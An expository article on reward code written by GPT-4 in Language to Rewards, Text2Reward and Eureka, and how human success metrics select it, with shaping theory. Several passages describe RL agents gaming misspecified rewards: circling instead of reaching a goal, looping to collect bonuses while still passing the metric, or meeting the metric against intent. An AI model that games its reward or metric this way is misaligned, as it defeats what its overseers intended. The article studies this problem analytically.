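# Reward code written by language models and the human success metrics that score it

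## Rewards, success metrics and what discovering an objective would mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives a description of its surroundings (the state), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward over an attempt. The code that computes the rewards is called the reward function. Engineers used to write that code by hand, but since 2023 several research groups have had large language models write it instead, in systems such as Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and Eureka.

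The running example is a robot arm that has to open a drawer. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested reward code written by the language model GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks, including this one. The policy takes in 23 numbers that describe the scene and outputs nine that control the arm.

The simplest reward for this task pays 1 when the drawer has slid out past a set point and 0 otherwise. That is a sparse reward: it pays only when the task is done. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and hardly ever gets the drawer open, so nearly every attempt returns zero, and the training algorithm has no way to tell a near miss from a hopeless one. A dense reward also pays for partial progress. One that Eureka produced for the drawer adds up three terms:

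- 1 / (1 + 20 × the distance from the gripper to the handle), which approaches 1 as the gripper arrives;
- exp(−20 × the summed distances of the two fingers from the handle), which is close to zero until the fingers are almost touching it;
- exp(20 × how far the drawer is open), which equals 1 for a closed drawer, about 7 at an opening of 0.1 and about 2,400 at 0.39.

An arm that learns from this code gets a reward signal from its first movements onward. Moving closer to the handle earns a small reward, closing the fingers on it adds a little more, and once the drawer moves, the last term is much larger than the others. Reward shaping means adding or changing terms like these to make a given goal easier to learn. One family of additions provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but designers don't have to limit themselves to it. Shaping is fiddly. In a 2023 survey by Serena Booth and colleagues,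 which Ma and colleagues cite as their motivation, 92% of the researchers and practitioners polled reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were sub-optimal.

### Three things that people call "the objective"

Ask what the drawer arm's objective is and there are three reasonable answers.

The objective could be the reward, the running total of the three terms above. Nothing else about the task reaches the policy during training. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing pieces of reward code, makes the stronger claim that the choice of reward therefore entirely determines the behavior the agent learns.

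The objective could be the success metric, written F, which people supply to score the trained policy. Eureka calls it the fitness function. For the drawer, F is 1[cabinet_pos > 0.39], meaning 1 if the drawer's position exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. The same formula can also serve as a sparse reward, and Ma and colleagues train one of their baselines on it. A formula is therefore a reward when it is used to train the policy and a success metric when it is used to score the policy afterwards.

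The objective could also be the intent, meaning what the people who set the task want, including whatever F leaves out. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, give the example of a user who tells a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether to pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both open the cabinet, but pulling the handle is less likely to damage the door or the robot. A metric that checks only how far the door has opened gives both the same score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the task metric may not fully align with human intent. Rewards that people write have the same problem. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as frequently misaligned with what the designer meant.

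A metric can also differ from the intended task in cruder ways. Eureka's benchmark suite includes two tasks, DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward, that are both described as closing an open door. One task's metric gives credit when door_handle_dist is above 0.5, and the other's when it is below 0.5. Unless the variable means different things in the two tasks, one of those metrics contradicts its task description, and a search that optimises F will follow the metric rather than the description.

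Authors switch between the three senses of "objective", often within a single paper. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the agent's "goal or objective" as maximising cumulative reward, and two pages later write of a "fitness objective", which is to maximise the food eaten. *STRIDE* (2025), which applies the Eureka approach to humanoid locomotion, uses "objective" for what the task's plain-language description conveys, which is closer to intent. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) is more careful than most. It separates the user's goal from the expert's 0-or-1 success function, and both from the reward and from the fitness function that steers the search.

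### The reward design problem

The formal problem behind Eureka is older than coding language models. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) framed the question of why animals find some things rewarding as an optimisation problem. Given an agent, a set of environments and a fixed fitness function (in nature, something like reproductive success), the problem is to find the reward function that gives the agent the highest expected fitness when it learns from that reward.

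In their Hungry-Thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. The researchers searched 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst, which is not part of the fitness function. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst.

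Ma and colleagues carry this over to code. A reward design problem is a tuple P = ⟨M, 𝓡, A_M, F⟩ (some restatements list the policy in place of the algorithm that produces it), with these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drawer task |
|---|---|---|
| M = (S, A, T) | The world model: the possible states S, the possible actions A, and the transition function T, which gives the next state after each action | The simulated arm and cabinet |
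| 𝓡 | The space of reward functions; R is one member of it | Every reward program the language model might write |
| A_M | The learning algorithm (not to be confused with the action set A), which takes a reward R and returns a policy | The training run on one reward |
| F | The success metric, which takes a policy and returns a score | 1 if the drawer passes 0.39, otherwise 0 |

The task is to find the reward R that maximizes F(A_M(R)), where A_M(R) is the policy trained on R and F scores that policy. The definition allows access to F only through queries, so the search can submit a policy and get a score back but can't see how the score is calculated.

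The search uses two nested loops. The inner loop, A_M, is an ordinary reinforcement-learning run in which the arm practises on one candidate reward and never receives F. The outer loop proposes candidate rewards, runs the inner loop on each, compares the F scores and keeps the best candidate as the starting point for the next batch. In Eureka, a language model proposes the rewards using the task description and part of the environment's code. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) treats this cycle of generating, training and scoring as a general framework that covers several earlier systems, and *MLREF* (2026) still states the same maximisation.

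When Ma and colleagues adapt the problem to language models, they add a string l, a sentence that specifies the task, which the model reads before writing any code. This sentence influences which candidate reward functions the model writes, but l does not appear in F(A_M(R)), so the choice among them depends on F alone.

A reward can also be scored only through the policy that one particular algorithm learns from it. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward may perform very differently when the algorithm's settings change. The best reward is therefore the best for a given learner, so it would be odd to treat it as a statement of what is worth achieving.

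### Two readings of the same search

On one reading, these systems discover objectives. Ma and colleagues come closest to this view. They report that some of Eureka's rewards correlate negatively with the human-written ones and still perform better, which they take to show that Eureka can "*discover* novel reward design principles that may run counter to human intuition". Singh and colleagues also speak of rewards "discovered through automated search". This reading has some merit, since nobody specified in the Hungry-Thirsty search that thirst mattered, yet the resulting agent walks back and forth between food and water.

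A companion experiment in the 2009 paper is an even better example. Food appears only in closed boxes, and in one condition there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain fitness during that half. The best of the 54,000 rewards searched still made opening boxes attractive from the start. An observer who watched only the first half would see the agent playing with boxes for no evident purpose, and might conclude that it had acquired a goal of its own.

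The other reading is that the search looks for a better training signal for a goal people have already fixed. In their problem statement, Ma and colleagues say that reward design should produce a "shaped reward function for a ground-truth reward function", since training directly on the ground truth can be too hard. Earlier work had the same aim. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), which evolved reward programs, examined whether alternate rewards let an agent learn a task more easily than the natural task-based reward does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces a line from that kind of evolutionary search to Eureka.

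Singh's experiments fit this second account at least as well as the first. The agent that played with boxes was ready to eat as soon as food appeared, and the search selected its reward for that reason. In Hungry-Thirsty, some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the winner did. These rewards scored worse because an agent rewarded too much for drinking does not eat often enough, so fitness determined how much reward drinking should get. Singh and colleagues write in the longer paper that a major function of such rewards is to compensate for the agent's limitations, such as a short lifetime.

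Part of the disagreement is about what "objective" means. If it means the reward, the claim that these searches find new objectives is true but not very interesting, because any engineer who adds a term to a reward function does the same. Ma and colleagues claim novel principles of reward design, which is a much weaker claim than novel goals. The claim has more substance under the other two senses of "objective". Here, "objective discovery" means a search that produces a new standard of success, not just a new reward that serves a given one.

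If reward search can discover an objective, it is a working example of an AI system deciding for itself what counts as doing well, and people who rely on a fixed metric to supervise such a system would have less control than they suppose. If it cannot, its successes are evidence of skill at reaching goals that people set, not proof that AI systems can set their own.

### Three tests for the evidence

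**Does the search change the standard of success?** Eureka's algorithm requires the metric F as an input, along with the task description and the environment code, and uses the same F to pick the winner at the end. To pass, a system would have to rewrite or replace its metric. Cardenoso (2025) argues for creating metrics automatically, because automated reward design still relies on metrics that people engineer, and these are unavailable or hard to formulate in new environments. A system that did this would not necessarily pass. If a language model turns the sentence "open the drawer" into a formula, it has written a new formula for a goal it was given. Changing a threshold from 0.39 to 0.35 would hardly count either.

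**Does the result look good by any measure other than F?** The outer loop keeps whatever scores highest on F, so we would expect a high final F on either reading. Independent evidence has to come from something the search did not optimise, such as the judgement of people who watch the arm move, a second metric, or a test on a real drawer. A policy that gets full marks on F while wrenching at the edge of the door meets the metric but not the intent. If the policy takes the handle even though F gives no extra credit for it, that suggests some of the intent got into the reward another way, most likely through what the language model learned from human text. That would be a useful result, but the search would have found something people already wanted, not a new objective.

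**Does the reward express a goal that F does not contain?** This is the hardest of the three to apply, because every dense reward has terms that F lacks. The drawer reward, for example, includes a term for keeping the fingers close to the handle, which F does not measure. The test is whether the extra term is a means to a higher F. The thirst penalty looks like one, because fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04 and was lower for larger and smaller values. The drawer-opening term is less clear. It keeps rising after the drawer passes 0.39, and at 0.45 it is more than three times as large as at 0.39, so the arm gets more reward for pulling the drawer further out even though F no longer increases. Strictly, that is a preference outside F, but it is probably just a by-product of using an exponential.

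A reward that favored a different goal at the expense of F would be much clearer evidence, but an outer loop that ranks candidates by F tends to discard such rewards. It can still keep a reward that prefers one of two options F scores equally, such as the handle over the edge of the door.

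## How Language to Rewards, Text2Reward and Eureka use a human success metric

Of the three systems, only Eureka has an outer loop, which lets it discard a reward that scores badly on F. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, and Xie and colleagues, in Text2Reward, also judged their robots by human-set standards, but only after GPT-4 had finished writing the reward. The content of their rewards must therefore have come from the instruction, other material in the prompt or what GPT-4 had learned in training.

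### Success measured afterwards

In Language to Rewards, an instruction such as "Open the drawer" goes through two calls to GPT-4 and then to a motion planner.

In the first call, GPT-4 fills in a form. For a robot arm with a five-fingered hand, the first line says that the palm should move close to an object, which GPT-4 picks from a list (apple, banana, drawer handle, faucet handle and so on). The next line places one object near another. Optional lines cover rotating an object, lifting it to a given height, and opening or closing the drawer or faucet. The form for a four-legged robot has blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the heading, the speed and the position of each foot.

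The second call turns the completed form into calls to functions that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand. For the drawer, two of these calls make up the reward:

- `set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")` rewards a smaller distance between palm and handle;
- `set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)` rewards a drawer that is closer to fully open.

Every reward in the system has the same mathematical form:

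R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each r is a residual, the gap between a quantity and its target ψ. If the robot should raise its body to height ψ and its current height is h, the residual is h − ψ. The function n turns the gap into a penalty that is lowest when the gap is zero, and w is its weight. GPT-4's output sets which terms are on and their targets, but it can't add new kinds of terms.

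The planner, MuJoCo MPC, then searches for movements that maximise this reward. At each control step it plans a short sequence of actions in simulation, sends the robot the current action, and plans again from the new state. Language to Rewards trains no policy, so it lacks the inner loop as well as the outer one.

Yu and colleagues also tested a version without the form, in which GPT-4 wrote the function calls straight from the instruction. When asked to open a drawer, that version often rewarded only the open drawer and left out the term that brings the hand to the handle. In the full system, the form has a required first line for where the palm should go, so the people who wrote the form deserve some of the credit for that shaping term.

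Language to Rewards uses the success metric only for evaluation and leaves its conditions out of the prompts. Yu and colleagues set 17 tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for the arm and hand, and wrote down the expected behaviour for each. Some of these criteria are exact: "Lift the object to 0.5 m" counts as done if the object stays above 0.4 m for one second, and the faucet valve has to turn 90 degrees. Others leave more to judgement, such as the requirement that a spinning robot reach "a fast turning speed".

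Language to Rewards generated 10 reward codes for each of 17 tasks and ran each code 50 times, for a total of 500 attempts per task. It reports that its system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for Code as Policies, a baseline in which GPT-4 combines ready-made skills such as closing the hand. The system's success rate was significantly higher than the alternatives' on 11 tasks and comparable on the other 6.

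The researchers calculate the overall pass rate as the share of tasks the system can solve if it generates N codes for each task and keeps the best performer. They use the success metric to select that code only when calculating the pass rate, and they don't return the result to GPT-4. If the 90% figure is this best-of-N pass rate, as seems likely, someone who generates a single reward and cannot score it should expect a lower success rate.

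The system also has an interactive mode that needs no written metric, in which the user watches the simulated robot and types corrections. Yu and colleagues used four instructions to get the four-legged robot to moonwalk. The last one explained that the robot should walk backward while its feet swing as if it were going forward. Moonwalking is not one of the 17 tasks, and the only test of success was whether the user liked what the robot did.

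### People who watch the videos

Text2Reward drops the form and the fixed menu of reward terms and has GPT-4 write an ordinary Python function, which can include if-else branches. The prompt outlines the environment as Python classes. One class lists what the code can read about the robot, such as how far the gripper is open, and another does the same for a cube. GPT-4 also gets a list of helpful functions.

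The prompt still includes a good deal of advice. For ManiSkill2, one of the two manipulation benchmarks, it lists the usual parts of a reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, a penalty on large actions, and extra constraints where the task implies them. It also recommends rewarding a task in stages. In the zero-shot setting, GPT-4 works from this material alone. In the few-shot setting, the system adds one example, the reward code for the task in its library with the most similar instruction. Xie and colleagues removed the expert's code for the task at hand from the library so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

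Next, the system runs the code and returns any error message to GPT-4 until the errors are gone, which cut the error rate from about 10% to near zero. In a separate check without repair, 87 of 100 zero-shot functions and 90 of 100 few-shot functions ran correctly. The most common mistake was using an attribute from a different class. Repair only ensures that the code runs, so if the task were to open a drawer, a reward for closing it would also pass.

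A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy using the finished code. Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings to get the best results from the experts' rewards, then used the same settings for the generated rewards.

Text2Reward reports that on most of its 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards led to success rates about as high as the experts' rewards did, or higher. The six locomotion tasks had no formula for success, so the authors watched videos of 100 attempts at each and agreed on which had succeeded. The success rates were between 94% and 100%. The paper doesn't describe using either kind of score to choose between rewards.

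GPT-4 still receives parts of the success condition through the task text. Four of the seven ManiSkill2 instructions state in words when the task is finished. For example, the instruction for opening a cabinet drawer says the task is finished when the drawer's joint position is larger than a target, which is the same kind of condition as Eureka's 0.39 threshold.

The few-shot examples can also add requirements that the instruction doesn't state. The instruction for the Lift Cube task asks the robot to lift a cube by 0.2 metres and doesn't mention holding still afterwards. The printed zero-shot reward doesn't check for stillness, but the few-shot reward gives a bonus of 5 only if the cube is high enough and no joint is moving faster than 0.2. The expert's reward for a neighbouring task, Pick Cube, has the same speed limit, the same bonus and the same formula for approaching the cube, so GPT-4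 almost certainly took the requirement from there. A reader who saw only the few-shot code might think GPT-4 had added the requirement without an example to copy.

Text2Reward's feedback stage gives people a more direct influence on the reward. After a training run, a person looks at the learning curve and at videos of the policy, but not at the code, and types a description of what went wrong and a suggestion. GPT-4 gets these comments along with its previous code and writes a new version. If the learning curve shows the success rate, as the curves in the paper do, the metric can also influence the next reward indirectly, by affecting what the person writes. Xie and colleagues intended this stage for general users, but wrote the comments in their experiments themselves.

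In the Stack Cube task, the robot must put cube A on cube B and let go. The first policy stacked the cube but kept hold of it, so the comment said that the robot should release cube A. The original instruction already included this, and the first reward already gave its bonus of 5 only if the gripper had let go. The only new information GPT-4 got from the comment was which part of the goal the robot was failing to reach. The revised reward adds 5 when the cube rests stably in place and another 5 once the gripper has released it.

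That policy succeeded only some of the time. A second comment asked for a denser reward, and GPT-4 added terms for holding the cube until it was in place and for opening the gripper after stacking. The two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when the starting code came from the few-shot setting, and by less when it came from the zero-shot setting.

The other case involves the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The instruction, "control the Ant to lie down", didn't specify which way up it should be, and under the first policy the Ant lay down in an orientation the user didn't want. The user replied that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the policy trained on the rewritten reward produced that orientation.

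This time the comment did change the standard of success. Both orientations fit the original sentence, but only one was acceptable after the correction. This is the closest Text2Reward comes to passing the first of the three tests in the previous section, and the new standard came from a person. In the locomotion results, lying down has a 98% success rate without any feedback. The user may have corrected a different reward from the one behind that result, but a judge who accepted either orientation could give a high mark to a policy that this user would reject.

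### A metric that chooses the reward

Eureka automates the step that Text2Reward leaves to a person watching videos. A script extracts the environment source code that computes the robot's observations, omitting any existing reward code. GPT-4 receives this code, the task description and some general tips, such as using exponentials to help keep a reward within a fixed range. The prompt has no template to fill in and no worked example from another task.

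Eureka has GPT-4 write 16 candidate rewards independently, so that at least one is likely to work, instead of repairing faulty code as Text2Reward does. Ma and colleagues found at least one working program in the first batch of 16 for every environment they tried. Eureka runs training once with each working candidate and puts the reward with the highest F into the prompt for the next batch.

Each search consists of five such batches, and the researchers run five searches per task, for a total of 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 candidates, including those that crash. They then do five new training runs with the final reward and report the average F score.

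Eureka's prompt for each new batch contains only the original instructions, the best reward from the previous batch and the report on how its training went, so GPT-4 has no record that an idea failed two batches ago. Each new batch builds on the previous batch's best reward, even if an earlier reward scored higher. The algorithm stores the best reward of the whole search separately and returns it at the end.

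The training report is what Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. Eureka requires every reward function to return its terms separately as well as their total. During training the system records the value of each term and of F at regular intervals, and the report lists these values with their maximum, mean and minimum. People wrote the advice that comes with it:

- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole reward.
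- If a term hardly changes during training, rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The report is this detailed because F alone can show that a reward failed but not which part caused the failure. When Ma and colleagues cut the report down to the values of F, the average normalised score on the nine tasks from the IsaacGym simulator fell by 28.6%. In a variant of the system, a person's written comments replace the automatic report.

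In the standard system, the prompt contains the values of F but not its formula, though GPT-4 often sees code for the quantities used to calculate F. For example, in the task where a humanoid has to run as fast as possible, F measures the change in distance from one step to the next. The observation code that GPT-4 receives calculates the distance to a target and keeps the previous value. In cases like this, F is not fully a "black box" to GPT-4.

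The selection is also noisy. Two training runs on the same reward can turn out differently, and each candidate gets only one, with settings that the benchmark's designers tuned for the human-written rewards. A good reward can lose because of an unlucky run. The winner of 16 single runs will also tend to have been lucky, so its score is probably a little too high. The five extra runs at the end correct for this in the reported result, but they happen too late to affect which rewards were selected.

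### From 9.29 to 10.43

Ma and colleagues print one step of the search in full for ShadowHand, where a simulated five-fingered hand must turn an object to a target orientation. F counts consecutive successes, and a success is a rotation within 0.1 of the target.

The winning reward from the first batch had a single term:

rotation reward = exp(−20 × rot_diff), where rot_diff = |object_rot · goal_rot − 1| / 2

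The dot product compares the object's orientation with the target. The term is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.05 when the object is a quarter turn away. The policy trained on it reached a maximum F of 9.29.

GPT-4 then received this code and three series of numbers, recorded every 300 rounds of training:

| Quantity | First value | Later values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation reward | 0.03 | Between 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.36 |
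| F, labelled "success_rate" | 0.00 | Rising steadily from 0.83 to 8.83 | 9.29 |
| Episode length | 7 | Between about 378 and 434 | 482 |

Oddly, the rotation reward levels off almost at once while the number of successes keeps climbing. One likely reason is that the hand gets a new target after every success, so the object spends much of its time away from its target. The reward formula may also contribute. Orientation is represented by four numbers, and changing the sign of all four describes the same orientation, but the code gives a reward of 1 for a match and almost 0 for the same match with the signs flipped.

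GPT-4 didn't mention either possibility. It described the rotation reward as stable and "mostly adequate", although according to the advice in the prompt, a term that hardly changes is a problem. It noted that the success score was rising, and it took the varying episode lengths as a sign that the agent was not performing consistently. It proposed penalizing large angular velocities to "reinforce stable spinning behavior".

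The new reward subtracts this penalty from the unchanged rotation term. The penalty is zero while the object's angular speed v is 5 or less, and exp(−10 × (v − 5)) above that. Because the exponent is negative, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, from close to 1 just above 5 to 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5. GPT-4 described the term as a penalty for high speeds, but it significantly penalises only speeds just above 5.

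The score still rose about 12%, to 10.43. The penalty may have helped despite the mistake, because a hand that turns the object slowly would lose reward as soon as it crossed 5 and might learn to stay below that. The gain may also be luck, since each score in the printed example comes from a single training run and the second reward was the best of its batch.

Either way, Eureka kept the code because F was higher, and GPT-4's mistaken description of the code did not affect the choice. The example is weak evidence for objective discovery. Steady spinning is not part of F, but GPT-4 proposed it as a way to get more consistent performance, and the code barely implements it.

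A second printed step, from the humanoid task, shows how a preference outside F can get into a reward. In the training report, a term for upright posture stayed between 3.25 and 3.31 after the first snapshots. This time GPT-4 followed the advice and rescaled the term, but the new scale made it even flatter, so posture almost stopped counting. GPT-4 also rescaled the speed term and added a penalty on large actions to save energy. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

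Saving energy is not part of running as fast as possible. The penalty may have improved the running, or it may have been useless and stayed in the program because another change in the same rewrite raised the score. F gives one number for the whole program, so a good term can raise the score even if the program also contains a useless or slightly harmful one.

People write the standard of success in all three systems, but the systems differ in how they use the scores and how much else people contribute.

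| | Language to Rewards | Text2Reward | Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the success metric? | The authors, for each of 17 tasks | Manipulation: a success rate for each benchmark task. Locomotion: the authors' verdict on videos | The designers of the benchmarks |
| Does it select rewards? | No, except when the authors count the best of N codes in the pass rate | No | Yes, in every batch and at the end |
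| Does GPT-4 receive its values? | No | Not directly; a person's comments may reflect them | Yes, as a series recorded during training, but without the formula |
| Task text | A short instruction, plus corrections in interactive mode | An instruction, which sometimes states the success condition, plus comments on videos | The benchmark's own description where possible |
| State variables | A fixed list of objects and robot quantities | An outline of the environment in Python classes | The environment's observation code |
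| Reward-writing help | The form, the reward terms and their default weights | Typical reward ingredients, useful functions and, in the few-shot setting, an example | General tips and advice on reading the training report |
| Training settings | None, because a planner replaces training | Tuned for the experts' rewards | Tuned for the human-written rewards |

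## Theory: what a reward search can change when the metric is fixed

Eureka kept a penalty that GPT-4 had described wrongly, because the policy trained with it scored higher on F. Almost any term can end up in a reward selected this way. The term may or may not change what the trained robot does, a question that reinforcement-learning researchers studied long before language models could write code.

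### Additions that leave the best policy alone

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) uses this example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that deals with this problem, to show that such failures also occur outside contrived examples.

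The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Minus the distance to the goal would do. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, add this to the task's own reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the discount factor γ is a number just below 1, and the learner multiplies a reward by γ once for each step before the reward arrives. For any Φ, the addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

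The reason is that the additions cancel. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they sum to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on until only −Φ(s₀) remains. If the attempt ends, the final state needs a potential of zero. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gets the same adjustment. An agent that goes in a circle loses, on leaving each state, whatever that state's potential added when it entered.

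Klassen sets out the formal proof using the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides turns the Bellman equation of the original task into that of the shaped task. All the actions available in state s lose the same Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. The shift applies to every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

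The ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy. This makes learning easy but requires the designer to know the solution already, so designers use an estimate. In a grid world where a move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the rough number of moves still needed, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with Φ built into its initial estimates. With enough experience, the learner overwrites those estimates. A search limited to potential-based terms could therefore speed up learning but could not change which policy is best for the task.

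### Why generated rewards carry no such guarantee

The drawer reward that Eureka produced lacks the required form in two ways. First, its terms reward the positions of the gripper and the drawer at each step without subtracting anything for their previous positions, so an arm that stays at the handle keeps receiving reward. Second, the theorem concerns terms added to the task's own reward, but the drawer code has no test for the 0.39 threshold and uses its three terms in place of one. Penalties on large actions, which Text2Reward's prompt recommends, don't fit the form either, because Φ depends only on the state.

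Ng and colleagues also showed that, without knowledge of how the environment behaves, no other form of addition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. Other additions can still preserve them in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising every change to a reward that does so.

A reward without the guarantee isn't necessarily a bad one. An arm that holds the handle of a closed drawer gets at most 3 per step from Eureka's reward, one from each term. With γ at 0.99, that adds up to at most 300 if it holds on for ever, while a single step with the drawer at 0.39 gives about 2,400. The arm therefore has little to gain from just holding the handle, although no theorem rules it out. But naively formulated rewards can conflict with the behaviour the designer wants, which is why Jeon, Heim and colleagues used the potential-based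 form in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*.

An engineer could restore the guarantee by having GPT-4 write only Φ and using fixed code to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a sparse reward. This would have a drawback, discussed below, for learners that never get close to the best policy.

### A loop that F catches and a delay that it misses

Take an agent on a line, two steps from a goal that pays 1 and ends the attempt. The designer adds 0.1 for each step closer, and a step back costs nothing, as with the bicycle. With γ at 0.99:

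- Going straight earns 0.1 on the first step and 1.1 on the second, so it is worth 0.1 + 0.99 × 1.1 ≈ 1.19.
- Stepping forward and back for ever earns 0.1 on every other step, so it is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03.

An agent that maximises this reward never reaches the goal. The potential-based repair sets Φ to −0.1 times the distance to the goal, which gives −0.2 at the start, −0.1 halfway and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now gives a reward of 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.2 = 0.101, and stepping back gives 0.99 × (−0.2) + 0.1 = −0.098, so the round trip yields almost no reward.

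An outer loop whose F counts arrivals can compare the two rewards. If the inner loop finds the best policy for each, the first reward produces an agent that loops and scores 0, and the repaired reward produces one that arrives and scores 1. The outer loop then drops the first reward without analyzing its form. Selection on F can therefore remove by trial some of the shaping errors that the theorem rules out by proof, namely those that lower F.

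A small change to the example produces an error that F does not detect. Suppose each attempt stops after 20 steps and the agent observes a clock. The plan that maximizes the first reward is then to step forward and back nine times, collecting 0.1 each time, and walk into the goal on the last step. Because the agent reaches the goal, it gets the maximum score on F.

| Behaviour | Goal reward only | With 0.1 per step closer | With the potential-based term | F |
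|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 0.99 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1 |
| Goes back and forth nine times, then arrives | 0.83 | 1.82 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Goes back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.03 | 0.20 | 0 |

The potential-based column equals the goal-only column plus 0.2 in every row, so the three behaviours have the same order in both. The flat bonus reverses that order, but F detects only the last row.

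The size of the bonus matters too. Below about 0.02 per step, going straight is again the best plan, so the reward is harmless in this world. A designer who tested it here could still see the loop return on a longer track, where the goal's 1 is discounted more heavily.

### Policies that F cannot tell apart

When two policies have the same F, the outer loop has no basis for choosing between the rewards that produced them. Potential-based shaping would preserve the tie, because policies with equal value under the task's own reward still have equal value after the shaping term is added. Ordinary generated code usually breaks the tie by rewarding distances, speeds and postures that F ignores. Which policy it favors then depends on what GPT-4 tends to write and on chance.

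A robot can open the cabinet by the handle or by the edge of the door. Suppose that 12 of the 16 rewards in a batch lead the arm to the handle, four lead it to the edge, and all 16 policies open the cabinet every time. A random choice among the 16 then keeps a handle reward three times out of four. That ratio comes entirely from GPT-4's tendency to write handle rewards more often. Since the next batch builds on the winner, a feature selected by chance has a good chance of staying in the code.

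Exact ties are rare when F is an average over many attempts, but near-ties cause a similar problem. A difference between 0.97 and 0.98 may be due only to a lucky training run. If pulling the door by its edge is slightly easier to learn, policies that do so will score a little higher after a fixed amount of training, and the outer loop will favour them even though the cabinet's owner would not. The humanoid that throws its package, described in the section on judging behaviour, likewise succeeded without doing what people had asked.

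A search with a fixed metric F allows a preference that F does not contain only when candidates tie on F. F does not select for or against that preference, so if the final reward favours the handle, this should not be credited to the search.

### Why the best reward can differ from the designer's measure

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but that guarantee is of little use to a learner that can't reach the policy. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) separate the designer's goals from the agent's. The designer uses one reward to score behaviour and chooses another, the internal reward, for the agent to maximise so that its behaviour scores well. Most reinforcement learning uses the same reward for both purposes. Sorg and colleagues argue that agents with limits should often get a different reward from the designer's, and that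 how it should differ depends on those limits.

Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms. The bird lives in a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can't detect the worm until both are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

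The bird learns a model of its world from experience and plans with it. The model assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant, which is false here, because the bird would need to remember which corridors it has just checked. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

reward = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The second term pays for doing something it hasn't done recently.

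| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten, average of 200 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's own measure | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird whose reward is exactly what the designer cares about eats about one worm in its life. Its model predicts food where it has found food before, and the bird gets stuck. A bird that moves at random does far better. The best reward puts nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating and leads the bird to check the corridors systematically.

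Sorg and colleagues ran the same task and weights for 200,000 steps, so their figures come from a longer run of the same experiment and are not an independent confirmation. They also tested a bird that keeps track of where it has looked. The novelty reward made up for a good part of the forgetful bird's missing memory. With it, that bird ate 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for the bird that kept track.

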